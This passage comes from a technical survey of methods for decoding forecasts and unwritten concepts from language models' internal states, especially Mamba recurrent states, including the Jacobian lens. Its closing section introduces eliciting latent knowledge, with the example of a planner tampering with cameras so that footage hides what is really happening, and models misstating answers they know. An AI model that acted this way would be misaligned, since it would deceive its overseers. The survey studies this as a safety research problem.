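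- **Learned prompt.** The procedure is the same, but ten trained vectors take the place of the generic words. Training adjusts them until the continuation matches what the model would have written after the original text.

The learned prompt did best. At the best layer, its top prediction for N = 1 matched GPT-J's own output more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. At positions after a lowercase word, the most common kind, the learned prompt scored 51.9% at layer 14, while the fixed prompts scored 19.2% and the two linear maps scored 20.8% and 26.4%.

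Accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer, while accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle of the network. This fits the finding of Shai and colleagues that the last layer can lose information that is only useful for predicting later tokens.

The model's confidence in its next token was a good guide to when the forecasts were reliable:

| Model's confidence | Learned-prompt accuracy at N = 1 |
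|---|---|
| 0–30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| 90–100% | 95% |

Accuracy would probably be lower than 48% on unselected text. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and text is easier to predict in such places.

The other feature is that, according to the paper's equations, the second run with the learned prompt also receives the tokens in between. To predict "York", it has both the saved vector and the word "New", and as a full language model it can predict what tends to follow "New". The bigram baseline corrects for this only crudely. A better baseline would keep the learned prompt and the word "New" but leave out the saved vector. The two linear maps don't receive the in-between tokens, and they scored much closer to the bigram model.

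### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu et al., 2024) generalises the method of moving a vector into another prompt. A researcher takes the vector $h$ from a chosen layer and position of a source run, applies a function $f$ to it, and puts the result at a chosen layer and position of a target run. The target run can use a different prompt or even a different model. The logit lens is the case where $f$ leaves the vector unchanged and the target is the model's last layer. The tuned lens uses a trained linear map as $f$. The prompt methods of Future Lens keep the same model and layer and change only the prompt.

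The target prompt determines what the researcher learns. A prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat; blue → blue;", leads the model to name the token the vector stands for. From about layer 10 upwards, this predicted the next token better than the logit lens and the tuned lens in all the models tested. Other prompts elicit an attribute, such as a country's capital. This approach used no training data, yet did significantly better than trained probes on six of twelve such tasks.

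Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the computation after the transfer can add information, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the vector contained it. For example, if the vector encodes "Lyon", the target run can add "France". They can guarantee only that the target run has no access to the rest of the source prompt.

### Carrying the methods over to a recurrent state

Each of the four Future Lens methods has a natural counterpart for the recurrent state. The sizes below are for one layer of Mamba-2 2.7B, using two thin matrices of inner dimension 64 instead of a full matrix.

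| Future Lens method | Counterpart for one layer's recurrent state |
|---|---|
| Direct vocabulary map | Map the 655,360 state numbers to about 50,000 scores (45 million weights) |
| Map to a future vector | Map the state to the final residual vector N tokens later (42 million weights) |
| Fixed prompt | Load the saved state, then run the model on a generic prompt |
| Learned prompt | Load the saved state, then run the model on trained vectors |

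The two maps need few precautions beyond those for any probe on the state, such as standardising the state's values. A map trained for N = 1 should use the model's own continuation as its target, as Future Lens does, because the aim is to predict what the model will write, not how the original text continues.

Transplanting a state takes more thought. A residual vector acts at the position where the researcher inserts it. A recurrent state affects the output only when a later token reads it, so the target run needs at least one token after the transplant. The simplest arrangement is to load the saved state into layer ℓ before the target prompt begins and leave every other layer at zero. The layers below ℓ then behave exactly as they would without the transplant, so layer ℓ receives the same inputs and sets the same gates. In Mamba-2, its state after a prompt of m tokens is therefore

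$$S_m = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i\Big) S^{\text{saved}} + S^{\text{prompt}}_m$$

where $S^{\text{prompt}}_m$ is the state that the prompt would have produced by itself. If a head keeps 95% of its state at each token, a ten-token prompt leaves 60% of the saved state, and a fifty-token prompt leaves 8%. Short prompts are therefore better, and a learned prompt could find inputs that keep the decay small. In Gated DeltaNet the prompt can also overwrite parts of the saved state. In Mamba-3 the researcher has to express the saved state in the right rotated coordinates.

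Transplanting the state of one layer may not be enough, because the states of the other 63 layers contain nothing from the source text, and such a mismatch never occurs in training. Transplanting a block of neighbouring layers would have a stronger effect, but each added layer brings the experiment closer to simply continuing the source text. Transplanting all the layers, along with the convolutional states, would be the same as continuing it. A result is therefore hard to interpret without the number of layers transplanted and a comparison with states from unrelated texts.

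The caveat about Patchscopes also matters more for recurrent models. In a transformer, the transplant cuts the target run off from the source prompt, but a recurrent state is the layer's memory of that prompt, so transplanting it brings much of the prompt along. If the model then outputs "France", it may have computed this during the target run from "Lyon" stored in the state. A successful transplant would show that the layer's state is enough for the model to produce the later word, but not that the state already contained it.

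Nobody appears to have published work applying Future Lens or Patchscopes to the recurrent state of a language model, although Paulo and colleagues suggested both in 2024. Sen Sharma and colleagues moved residual vectors and layer outputs between two runs of Mamba, but not the recurrent state. Wang and Reid built a lens from the state's average effect on later outputs, but they used it to find concepts rather than to predict particular tokens.

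The closest work to a transplant is by Kvedaras and Rasymas, who copied Gated DeltaNet states between Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B, with a small linear correction for each head. They wanted one model to take over the other's conversation without rereading it. The receiving model could still find a fact hidden in a 128,000-token text. But it had also received a translated attention cache, so we can learn little from this result about what the recurrent state contributed.

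A better hint comes from a different pair of models, where the source had no recurrent state to copy, so they rebuilt one for the receiving model, Kimi-Linear. Using a state of zero instead raised the KL divergence from 0.082 to 0.344, measured against the model's normal predictions. The hybrid's recurrent layers evidently carry information for later tokens that the attention cache doesn't replace.

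### Do models prepare for later tokens?

A probe may predict later tokens because the model computes information early for later use, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching. It may also succeed because the information that helps with the present token happens to help with later ones, which they call breadcrumbs. Pre-caching gives researchers more reason to expect predictions that aren't obvious from the text so far.

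The difference shows up in how a model learns. Let $\mathcal{L}_j$ be the prediction loss at position j, and let $\nabla_{\theta_i}$ be the gradient that counts only the use of the model's weights at position i. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, split the training signal for a text of T tokens into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{i=1}^{T-1} \Big[ \underbrace{\nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L}_i}_{\text{prediction}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \mathcal{L}_j}_{\text{state}} \Big]$$

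The prediction term improves the output at position i, while the state term improves the information that position i passes to later positions. In the earlier example, the state term trains the model to distinguish Lyon from Leeds when the next token is a comma.

Wu and colleagues trained transformers without the state term, which they call myopic training. Such a model can leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. Their artificial task used the random numbers $x_n$ from before. At each position the right output was usually $x_n$, but with probability p it was the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. A two-layer transformer can't easily compute ten sines at once, so it does better if it computes each one when its number arrives.

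| Loss | p = 1.0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.0074 | 0.0030 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Myopic training | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.10 |

With each loss divided by p, always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. At p = 0.01, there is a 90% chance that the model never needs a given sine, yet normal training still taught it to do well on the rare positions that need one. The linear probe detected $\sin(10x_n)$ after the first layer, at the position where $x_n$ arrived.

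On natural language, the gap was much smaller. Myopic training made a model the size of GPT-2 only slightly worse, which favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Pre-caching grew with model size and was no longer negligible in Pythia 2.8B.

How far ahead a model prepares also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed a model's computation before its first output token into a short code and measured how much information this code contained about later tokens. On text from an artificial grammar, the information faded within a few tokens. On a path-finding task, where a good first step depends on the destination, the code still contained comparatively more information about later tokens.

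When one vector has to serve both the present prediction and later ones, the two uses may interfere with each other. Monea and colleagues tested this by inserting an extra position after every token of a transformer. The model makes its prediction at the extra position and discards what that position stored after a window of 64 tokens, so only the ordinary positions serve as long-term memory. The separated model had a lower loss at all five sizes from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and the improvement grew from 0.042 to 0.068. A control with the same extra computation but no separation also improved, but its loss remained about 0.02 higher than the separated model's.

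They also measured the two terms of the gradient directly. At every distance up to 512 tokens, the memory positions received relatively more gradient from future losses than the positions of a standard transformer, and the prediction positions received less. When they limited the memory to the last 64 tokens, the separated model's performance fell 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as the control's, so it was relying on what it had stored.

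Both teams studied only transformers. A recurrent layer already separates the two jobs to some extent, because it can write content to its state and use a readout C that keeps that content out of the current output. What it writes still comes from the same residual vector that the model uses for its next prediction, so some competition probably remains. If the separation helps, the recurrent state should be a better place than the residual stream to look for preparation. Training a small Mamba myopically would directly test whether the model prepares at all.

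### A plan inside a recurrent network

The best example of a long forecast decoded from a recurrent state comes from Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of 1.29 million parameters trained to play the game by reinforcement learning. The network has three LSTM layers whose units form a grid matching the board, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move.

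At each square, the three layers' memory cells and outputs contain 192 numbers in total. The researchers trained linear probes on these numbers to predict in which direction, if any, a box would next leave that square. The probes had an F1 score of 86.4%, and they predicted box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

The probes probably did not do the planning themselves. Each one is linear and takes input from a single square, whereas a plan depends on walls, boxes and targets all over the board. When the researchers ran the network for several steps at the start of a level without letting it move, the plan that the probes decoded became longer and more accurate. The network received the same picture at every step, so the improvement must have come from its own computation. Six such steps also raised the share of levels it solved by 4.7%.

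The team then edited the state to change the box probe's output, and the network's next action followed the edit in 49.3% of cases. Many edits specified a push that would obviously ruin the level. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without ruining the level, the success rate was 82.5%. A second probe, for the player's own movements, had an F1 score of 72.3%, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time. The player's path can thus be predicted from the network's state, but this forecast seems to have little influence on the path itself.

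In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan is stored in certain channels of the network's state. Each of these channels stands for one direction, and a high value at a square means that a box there will move that way. The network's weights extend the planned paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and put negative values at obstacles.

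A language model's state is unlikely to be as orderly as the Sokoban network's. The Sokoban network receives the whole board as input, its state has the same layout as the board, and its rewards depend on moves far in the future. Text has no such grid to show where the tenth word from now might be represented, and next-token training rewards preparation only to the extent that it helps later predictions. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can put a plan dozens of steps long into a recurrent state, where linear probes can decode it.

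### Forecasting a property of the whole response

People often don't need the exact words of a coming response, and it may be enough to know whether the model will refuse or how likely it is to give the same answer if asked again. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained models to forecast two such properties of reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The forecasts cover how often a model would repeat its answer on a new run and how much the answer depends on each part of the prompt.

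To get labels for the first property, they ran the model ten times on every prompt and counted matching answers. The forecaster starts as a copy of the same model, reads one complete run and outputs a number between 0 and 1. On mathematics, fact-checking and logic problems, the forecaster was more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were when given the same text, and it used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computation.

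This differs from a probe on the state in two ways. First, the forecaster reads a finished response, so it forecasts other runs rather than the one in progress. Second, the researchers retrained the whole copy. The forecasts got worse when they kept the copy's weights fixed and trained only the part that produces the number, a setup closer to an ordinary probe. Their second test model, Qwen3.5-2B, comes from a family whose larger members are Gated DeltaNet hybrids, but they did not examine recurrent states separately.

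With a pure recurrent model, collecting labels for a response that has not yet begun would take little compute. One can save the state at the end of the prompt, start many continuations from it without reading the prompt again, and record what share end in a refusal or a correct answer. A probe on each layer's saved state then learns to predict that share. The standard error of the share is at most 0.16 with ten continuations and at most 0.05 with a hundred. The probe would have to outperform a classifier given only the text of the prompt, since the wording of a question often shows how hard it is or whether a model is likely to refuse.

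## Reading concepts the model uses but does not write

When a model works out "Seattle" before answering "Canada", even a perfect forecast of its output will not contain "Seattle". Training a map to match the output does not teach it to show such intermediate concepts. A probe could detect this one, but someone would first have to think of Seattle and collect labelled examples. The Jacobian lens requires neither labels nor a guess about what to look for, and a version for the recurrent state has existed since September 2026.

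### How the Jacobian lens works

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the lens. The lens matches a vector to a word by the vector's effect on what the model writes. For example, if adding a little of a vector to the residual stream makes the model more likely to write "spider", now or later, across many unrelated texts, the lens matches that vector to "spider".

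Derivatives measure such consequences. Take the residual vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer ℓ and token t, and the final-layer vector $h_{\text{final},t'}$ at the same token or a later one. The derivative of one with respect to the other is a matrix, called a Jacobian. It gives the change in each number of the final vector for a small change in each number of the earlier one. The lens uses the average of these matrices over many texts and over all pairs of positions:

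$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\; t,\; t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

The matrix $J_\ell$ maps the vector into the final layer's coordinates, and the model's normalisation and unembedding turn the result into a ranked list of words. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this method is the logit lens.

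Averaging across texts separates general effects from accidental ones. Suppose a small step in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another. A small step in a second direction raises the score of "eight" by 4 in the first text and lowers it by 4 in the other. The average effect is 2 for "spider" and 0 for "eight", so the lens links the first direction to "spider" but does not link the second to "eight".

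Gurnee and colleagues fitted the lens by running the model on 1,000 ordinary texts of 128 tokens each. One backward pass gives the derivatives of one number in the final vector with respect to every earlier layer, so a model with vectors of 2,560 numbers needs 2,560 backward passes per text. The lens only has to be fitted once, and each reading afterwards takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

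The tuned lens, by contrast, is trained to match the model's output, so it tends to show the answer early. On a question with the intermediate concept "Mars" and the answer "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way up the network, whereas the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens is not trained to match the output, and it is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider an advantage.

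### Results on transformers

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on Gemma-3-4B, an open transformer with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it.

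Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six families of prompts, each requiring a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably in all six, even when fitted on only ten texts. Its margin over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and larger for arithmetic and spelling mistakes.

They also checked that the model used the concepts the lens found. Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of its residual stream, it answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions, these swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

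However, the readout can show a concept that doesn't matter to the task at hand. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout whether the model had to continue the passage or name an author who wrote in that language. Replacing the concept "Spanish" with "French" changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish. The model may also have information that the readout doesn't show. It could break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the readout, although it must have been tracking line length in some form.

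The lens can name a concept only if its word is a single token. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot", and the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to fix this by averaging the model's vectors just before each of about 12,700 common words, which gives each word its own direction. This worked for longer words, but it partly brought back the tuned lens's tendency to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps. With either approach, readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

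Attempts to repeat the results on other models have had mixed success. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work on language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of them on an open-weight model, according to the outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues that Anthropic published. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of GPT-2 and ranked the correct answer in the hundreds or thousands at most of them. A lens that predicts the output badly can be expected to rank the answer poorly, but the post reports that this one also did worse on a task that should have favoured it. Fitting the lens on 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. The lens may work less well on very small models, which matters here because the pure Mamba models are also small.

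### Two versions for the recurrent state

Wang and Reid extended the lens to Mamba by taking the derivative with respect to the recurrent state instead of the residual vector. A small change to the state $s_t$ can reach the output by two routes. It can go through the readout $y_t = C_t s_t$, which the layer adds to the current token's computation. It can also carry over into $s_{t+1}$, multiplied by $A_{t+1}$, and reach the output at a later token. These are the only routes because the layer computes its later A, B and C from the layers below, which this state cannot affect within a given text.

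Let Z be the sum of the final-layer vectors over the positions in the text. Vectors before token t contribute nothing to the derivative, since the future cannot affect them. The effect through the current readout is

$$r_t = \frac{\partial Z}{\partial y_t}\, C_t$$

and the effect through both routes follows by working backwards from the end of the text, where the two are equal:

$$g_t = r_t + g_{t+1} A_{t+1}$$

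Averaging $r_t$ over positions and texts gives the readout-only lens, and averaging $g_t$ gives the full lens.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the state is a single number, with decay A = 0.9 and readout weight C = 2 at every token. Suppose also that the downstream derivative $\partial Z/\partial y_t$ is 1 and that three more tokens follow the one of interest.

| Position | Readout-only effect | Full effect |
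|---|---|---|
| Three tokens later (end of text) | 2 | 2 |
| Two tokens later | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 |
| One token later | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 3.8 = 5.42 |
| Token of interest | 2 | 2 + 0.9 × 5.42 = 6.878 |

If the layer did not read the state at the token of interest, so that C was 0 there and 2 afterwards, the readout-only effect would be 0 and the full effect would be 4.878. The full version can therefore detect content the model is storing for later.

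The two lenses differ only in scale when the state has one number, and the final normalisation removes that difference, but with many numbers they weight the state differently. A second number with the same readout but a decay of 0.1 has a full effect of 2.222, so the full lens gives this slow number about three times the weight of the fast one, while the readout-only lens weights them equally. Endy and colleagues found that slowly decaying channels carry most of the factual information from a subject to the end of a prompt, which is a reason to prefer the full lens for facts.

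The name "readout-only" is slightly misleading because $y_t$ also feeds the layers above, whose states carry its effects to later tokens. This version leaves out only the later states of the layer it reads.

For one layer of Mamba-2 2.7B, the lens is a 2,560 × 655,360 matrix, which takes about 6.7 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. The lenses for all 63 layers that have one would take about 420 gigabytes. The last layer has no state lens because its output is the target. Storing a separate matrix for every token would take too much memory, so Wang and Reid compute the sum over tokens directly, using a running weight that decays with the state and grows by 1 at each token. In the example, the weights are 1, 1.9, 2.71 and 3.439. Multiplying each weight by the readout-only effect of 2 and adding the results gives 18.098, the same as the sum of the full effects in the table.

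The residual lens and the state lenses both produce vectors in the final layer's coordinates, so a researcher can add these vectors before turning them into words. One vector may be much longer than the other and dominate the sum, so Wang and Reid tried both a plain sum and a normalised one, in which each vector is scaled to length 1 before adding.

### Can the lens recover concepts from Mamba's state?

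Wang and Reid fitted lenses to Mamba-1 2.8B, Mamba-2 2.7B, two versions of Mamba-3 1.5B, the transformer Pythia 2.8B and the Nemotron 3.5 hybrid. The SISO version of Mamba-3 writes one value to each head per token, and the MIMO version writes several. Each fit used 1,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens, excluding the first 16 positions and the last position of each passage.

They then tested the lenses on the same six families of prompts that Gurnee and colleagues used. The examples below show the kind of concept each family requires.

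| Family | Prompts | Example of an unwritten concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 93 | "Seattle", in the question about the Space Needle |
| Multilingual | 107 | English "big", when the model gives the opposite of "small" in Chinese |
| Order of operations | 55 | 21, in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 |
| Poetry | 98 | the rhyme for the next line, read before that line begins |
| Association | 102 | something the text suggests without naming |
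| Typo correction | 96 | the correctly spelled word |

The score depends on the highest rank the lens gives the concept in any layer. For each k from 1 to 100, Wang and Reid computed the share of concepts in the top k, then took the area under this curve with k on a logarithmic scale. A concept at rank 1 scores 1, one at rank 10 scores about 0.5, and any beyond rank 100 scores 0.

Taking the best of 63 layers gives a lens 63 chances to be lucky. If each layer ranked Mamba's roughly 50,000 tokens at random, the score would still be about 0.03. These are Wang and Reid's results for Mamba-2, with the full lens for the state, the normalised sum for the combination and, as a control, the state's numbers in scrambled order:

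| Family | Residual, logit lens | Residual, Jacobian lens | State | State and residual | Scrambled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.379 | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.449 | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.647 | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
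| Typo correction | 0.292 | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

The state did better than the residual stream in every family, and much better than the scrambled control in every family except poetry. The lens used no labels, so it can't have learned that "Space Needle" goes with "Seattle", as a probe might. The later layers could in principle supply that link through their derivatives, but averaging them over 1,000 unrelated passages should leave little trace of any single landmark.

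Combining the two sources helped most on multihop questions, so the residual stream and the state seem to hold partly different information for those questions. Adding the residual stream made the reading slightly worse only in the association family. The plain sum beat the residual stream alone in all six families but beat the state alone in only two.

The gap between 0.460 and 0.795 on order of operations exaggerates the state's advantage, because the Jacobian lens works poorly on Mamba-2's residual stream. The logit lens scores 0.647 on the same vectors and also does better on the multilingual and poetry prompts. In Pythia, by contrast, the Jacobian lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens in all six families. The state in Mamba-2 still clearly beats the better of the two residual readings, but its lead is much smaller, at 0.148 on order of operations and 0.082 on multihop questions.

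It is unclear why the lens does worse on Mamba-2's residual stream. Deleting the lens's row for the stream's single oversized coordinate lowered the scores on multihop, multilingual and order-of-operations prompts, so that coordinate doesn't seem to be the cause. Averaging may instead hide too much variation between positions. Wang and Reid computed exact Jacobians at 200 positions in new texts, counting only effects at the same token. The average pairwise cosine similarity between these Jacobians was 0.033 at the bottom layer, 0.161 at layer 32 and 0.537 at layer 56. In the lower half of the network, a vector's effect depends so heavily on the surrounding text that no single matrix can describe it well.

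The two lenses also have access to different information. A concept the model computed five tokens ago may still be in the state but no longer in the current residual vector. A fairer comparison would let the residual lens search all earlier positions, which might close much of the gap.

When Wang and Reid restricted both lenses to the middle half of Mamba-2's layers, the state lens still scored higher than the residual stream lens in all six families, with 0.444 against 0.313 on multihop questions. The state's advantage therefore does not come only from layers near the input or output. Concepts on multihop, multilingual and arithmetic prompts also tended to become readable at earlier layers in the state than in the residual stream.

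### Why poetry fails, and what the strongest directions hold

On poetry, the residual lens scored 0.029, about what random rankings would give. The state scored 0.101, only 0.052 above its scrambled control. A lens would score about 0.1 if it ranked the planned rhyme first in one poem out of ten and outside the top 100 in the rest.

The low poetry score may not reflect a poor lens, because the score measures whether the lens finds the concept, not whether the model computed it, and a model of this size may not plan its rhymes. Pythia's poetry score was just as low, at 0.063. The same uncertainty applies to the other families. Mamba-2 answered only 25 of a separate set of 90 two-step questions correctly, so when the lens misses an intermediate concept, the model may not have computed it. Scoring only the prompts that the model answers correctly would help distinguish the lens's errors from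 the model's.

Wang and Reid also tested whether the two lenses find concepts in the same place. They picked the 16 directions in the final layer's coordinates on which the lenses' strongest effects agreed best. In Mamba-2's middle layers, these 16 out of 2,560 directions accounted for 55% of the residual lens's squared size and 66% of the state lens's. Keeping only these directions cut the combined multihop score from 0.679 to 0.233, while removing them lowered it only to 0.643, which suggests that the lenses read concepts mostly from other directions.

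Most of a small change's effect on the output thus seems to have little to do with any particular word. For typo correction, removing the shared directions improved the combined reading in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 SISO, with the largest gain in Mamba-1, from 0.712 to 0.853. Removing them would be easy to try on other tasks, though it made the association scores worse in all three models.

### Mamba-1 and Mamba-3

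Reading the state had an advantage in every Mamba model, though not in every family. The table gives the number of families, out of six, in which each reading beat the Jacobian lens on the residual stream.

| Model | Layers with a state lens | State alone | State plus residual, plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 63 | 5 | 6 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 63 | 6 | 6 |
| Mamba-3 SISO 1.5B | 23 | 5 | 5 |
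| Mamba-3 MIMO 1.5B | 23 | 4 | 5 |

The results in the column for the state alone are slightly inflated, because they come from whichever version of the state lens did best in each family. The counts also don't distinguish narrow wins from wide ones.

The normalised combination scored 0.554 on multihop questions in Mamba-1, 0.679 in Mamba-2 and 0.484 in Mamba-3 SISO. These scores don't show which Mamba design keeps concepts in the most readable form, because the models also differ in size, training and vocabulary. Mamba-3 also has only 23 layers with a state lens, so a concept has fewer chances to rank well. A fair comparison would need models of the same size trained on the same data, and nobody has yet fitted state lenses to such a set. It is also uncertain whether the results would hold in much larger pure Mamba models.

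### How long a concept stays readable

The Space Needle prompt shows that a concept can stay readable in the state after its rank falls in the residual stream. In Mamba-2, both lenses find "Seattle" at the end of the word "Needle". In layer 28, the state lens then ranks it first at every token up to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 at every layer during the words "its northern border" and returns to first place only at the final token.

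This is what one would expect from a recurrent model. The residual vector for "border" does not have to contain the city, but the state has to keep it for use a few words later.

Another prompt, which asks for the number of the month whose birthstone is the emerald, shows a different pattern. Mamba-2 correctly answers 5, and "May" becomes prominent in the residual stream near the end of the prompt, but it never enters the state lens's top 100. The model may have stored "emerald" and computed the month only when needed, in which case there was no "May" to store. Wang and Reid chose both prompts as illustrations and do not report how often either pattern occurs.

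The researchers' word lists are less selective. A prompt asks the model to remember 80 words, and at each comma the researchers count how many of the words read so far appear in the lens's top five in at least one layer. The count can exceed five because the top five can differ between layers. When Mamba-3 was given a list of 20 countries, 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities, the count was 6 after 20 words, 6 after 40, 5 after 60 and 9 after 80.

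| Model | What the lens reads | Words readable, average over the last quarter of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | state | 7.5 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | state | 6.7 |
| Mamba-3 SISO 1.5B | state | 5.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 hybrid | state | 3.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | residual stream | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | residual stream | 0.7 |

The word count depends on how many layers the lens is fitted to, so the first three rows are not evidence of a decline from one generation to the next. When Wang and Reid had fitted the lens to only some of Mamba-1's layers, they counted 0.3 words instead of 7.5. Mamba-2 went from 3.1 words with 23 fitted layers to 6.7 with 63. Mamba-3 reached 5.9 words with 23 fitted layers, considerably more than Mamba-2 with the same number.

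The counting method matters just as much. An alternative method approximates the lens's output vector as a sum of at most 25 word directions with positive weights, then counts the list words among them. This gave 18.7 words for Mamba-1 and 18.6 for Mamba-2. Neither method measures everything the state holds or requires the model to recite the list.

Some of these words may not be memories of individual items. Gurnee and colleagues found that when a transformer reads a list of animals, the lens soon shows nearly the whole family, including animals that come later in the list. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read were in the top 25 at any comma. Since the list given to Mamba-3 came in blocks of related words, a state that had kept only "countries" and "cities" might still produce some common names that were on the list. Counting how many equally common but unlisted countries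 and cities also appear would measure this effect. Lists of unrelated words would be a better test of memory.

### The Nemotron hybrid

Nemotron 3.5 has 52 blocks, of which 23 are Mamba-2 layers with a state to read. Adding the state to the residual reading improved the result in four of the six families, fewer than in any pure Mamba model. The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on Nemotron's residual stream in only one family.

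Nemotron's 3.1 words may mean that the model stores the list in its attention cache, which the lens doesn't cover, rather than in its recurrent layers. The result may also reflect the smaller number of layers with a state lens, since Mamba-2 also had 3.1 words when only 23 of its layers were read. Extending the lens to the cache would be a natural next step, because the cache's keys and values also affect later outputs and one can take derivatives with respect to them in the same way.

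### Recurrence over depth instead of text

"Recurrent" can also describe a transformer that applies the same layers several times to each token. This recurrence is over depth, and the model still keeps an attention cache for earlier tokens. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two such models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 runs two layers, then a core of four layers repeated a variable number of times (16 in this study), then two more layers.

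A lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed only punctuation in the first three passes because it missed the concepts the model was using. Wang and Reid found them by aiming a separate lens at the end of each pass. On a question about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, the first pass showed "boots" and "footwear", and the second already showed "Italy". Ouro's training makes the vector at the end of each pass readable as a prediction, and the next pass converts it back into a different form. The first lens failed because it relies on an average derivative, which can't track a concept through that conversion.

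In Huginn, each lens worked only for the last one or two passes before its target. In a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, lenses aimed at several depths could read "Tokyo" from the second or third pass through to the last. Huginn receives its input again at every pass, and it was recomputing the concept each time rather than remembering it. When the researchers stopped supplying the input after eight passes, the median rank of the answer worsened from 11 to 2,749 within one pass and then to about 40,000, which is chance.

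The same question arises for Seattle in Mamba-2. Layer 28 might have stored the city at "Needle" and kept it, or the layers below might have held "Space Needle" and supplied the city again at each later token. A layer can write only what its input contains, and "Seattle" was missing from the lens's top 100 tokens for the residual stream while it was still readable in the state. This favours storage, unless the residual stream carried the city in a form the lens couldn't decode. Blocking the layer's writes after "Needle" and reading the state again would show which explanation is right.

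The looped models Ouro and Huginn scored 2.4 and 1.8 remembered words, while the far larger Qwen3.6-27B scored only 0.7. Wang and Reid conclude that the counts measure how much the lens can decode, not how much the model holds. They also argue that the lens can't detect anything that isn't influencing the next token, such as a word the model is only storing. That seems too strong, because the lens applies the same matrix to every text. It can show a stored concept that isn't influencing the next token, as long as the concept lies in directions that usually affect current or later output.

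The lens was fitted on passages of at most 128 tokens, so the fitting never measured an effect more than about 110 tokens ahead. If part of the state specialises in information the model needs only hundreds of tokens later, such as the name of the user's cat, its average effect within a short passage will be small and the lens will barely detect it. This limitation matters for recurrent models because they rely on their state to carry such information. Fitting the full lens on longer texts would extend its reach but take more computation per text.

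## Eliciting answers the model withholds or misstates

A lens finds concepts that have their own word, such as "Seattle". Researchers usually use a probe to look for a different kind of fact, whether an answer is true. The hard case is when a model gives a wrong answer even though it has the information to give the right one.

### What a probe learns from human labels

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed this as an open problem in AI safety. In its example, quoted on LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page, a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planner picks actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows happy people whatever is really happening. The model may have predicted the tampering, but the predicted footage won't reveal it, so the problem is how to get the model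 to report it.

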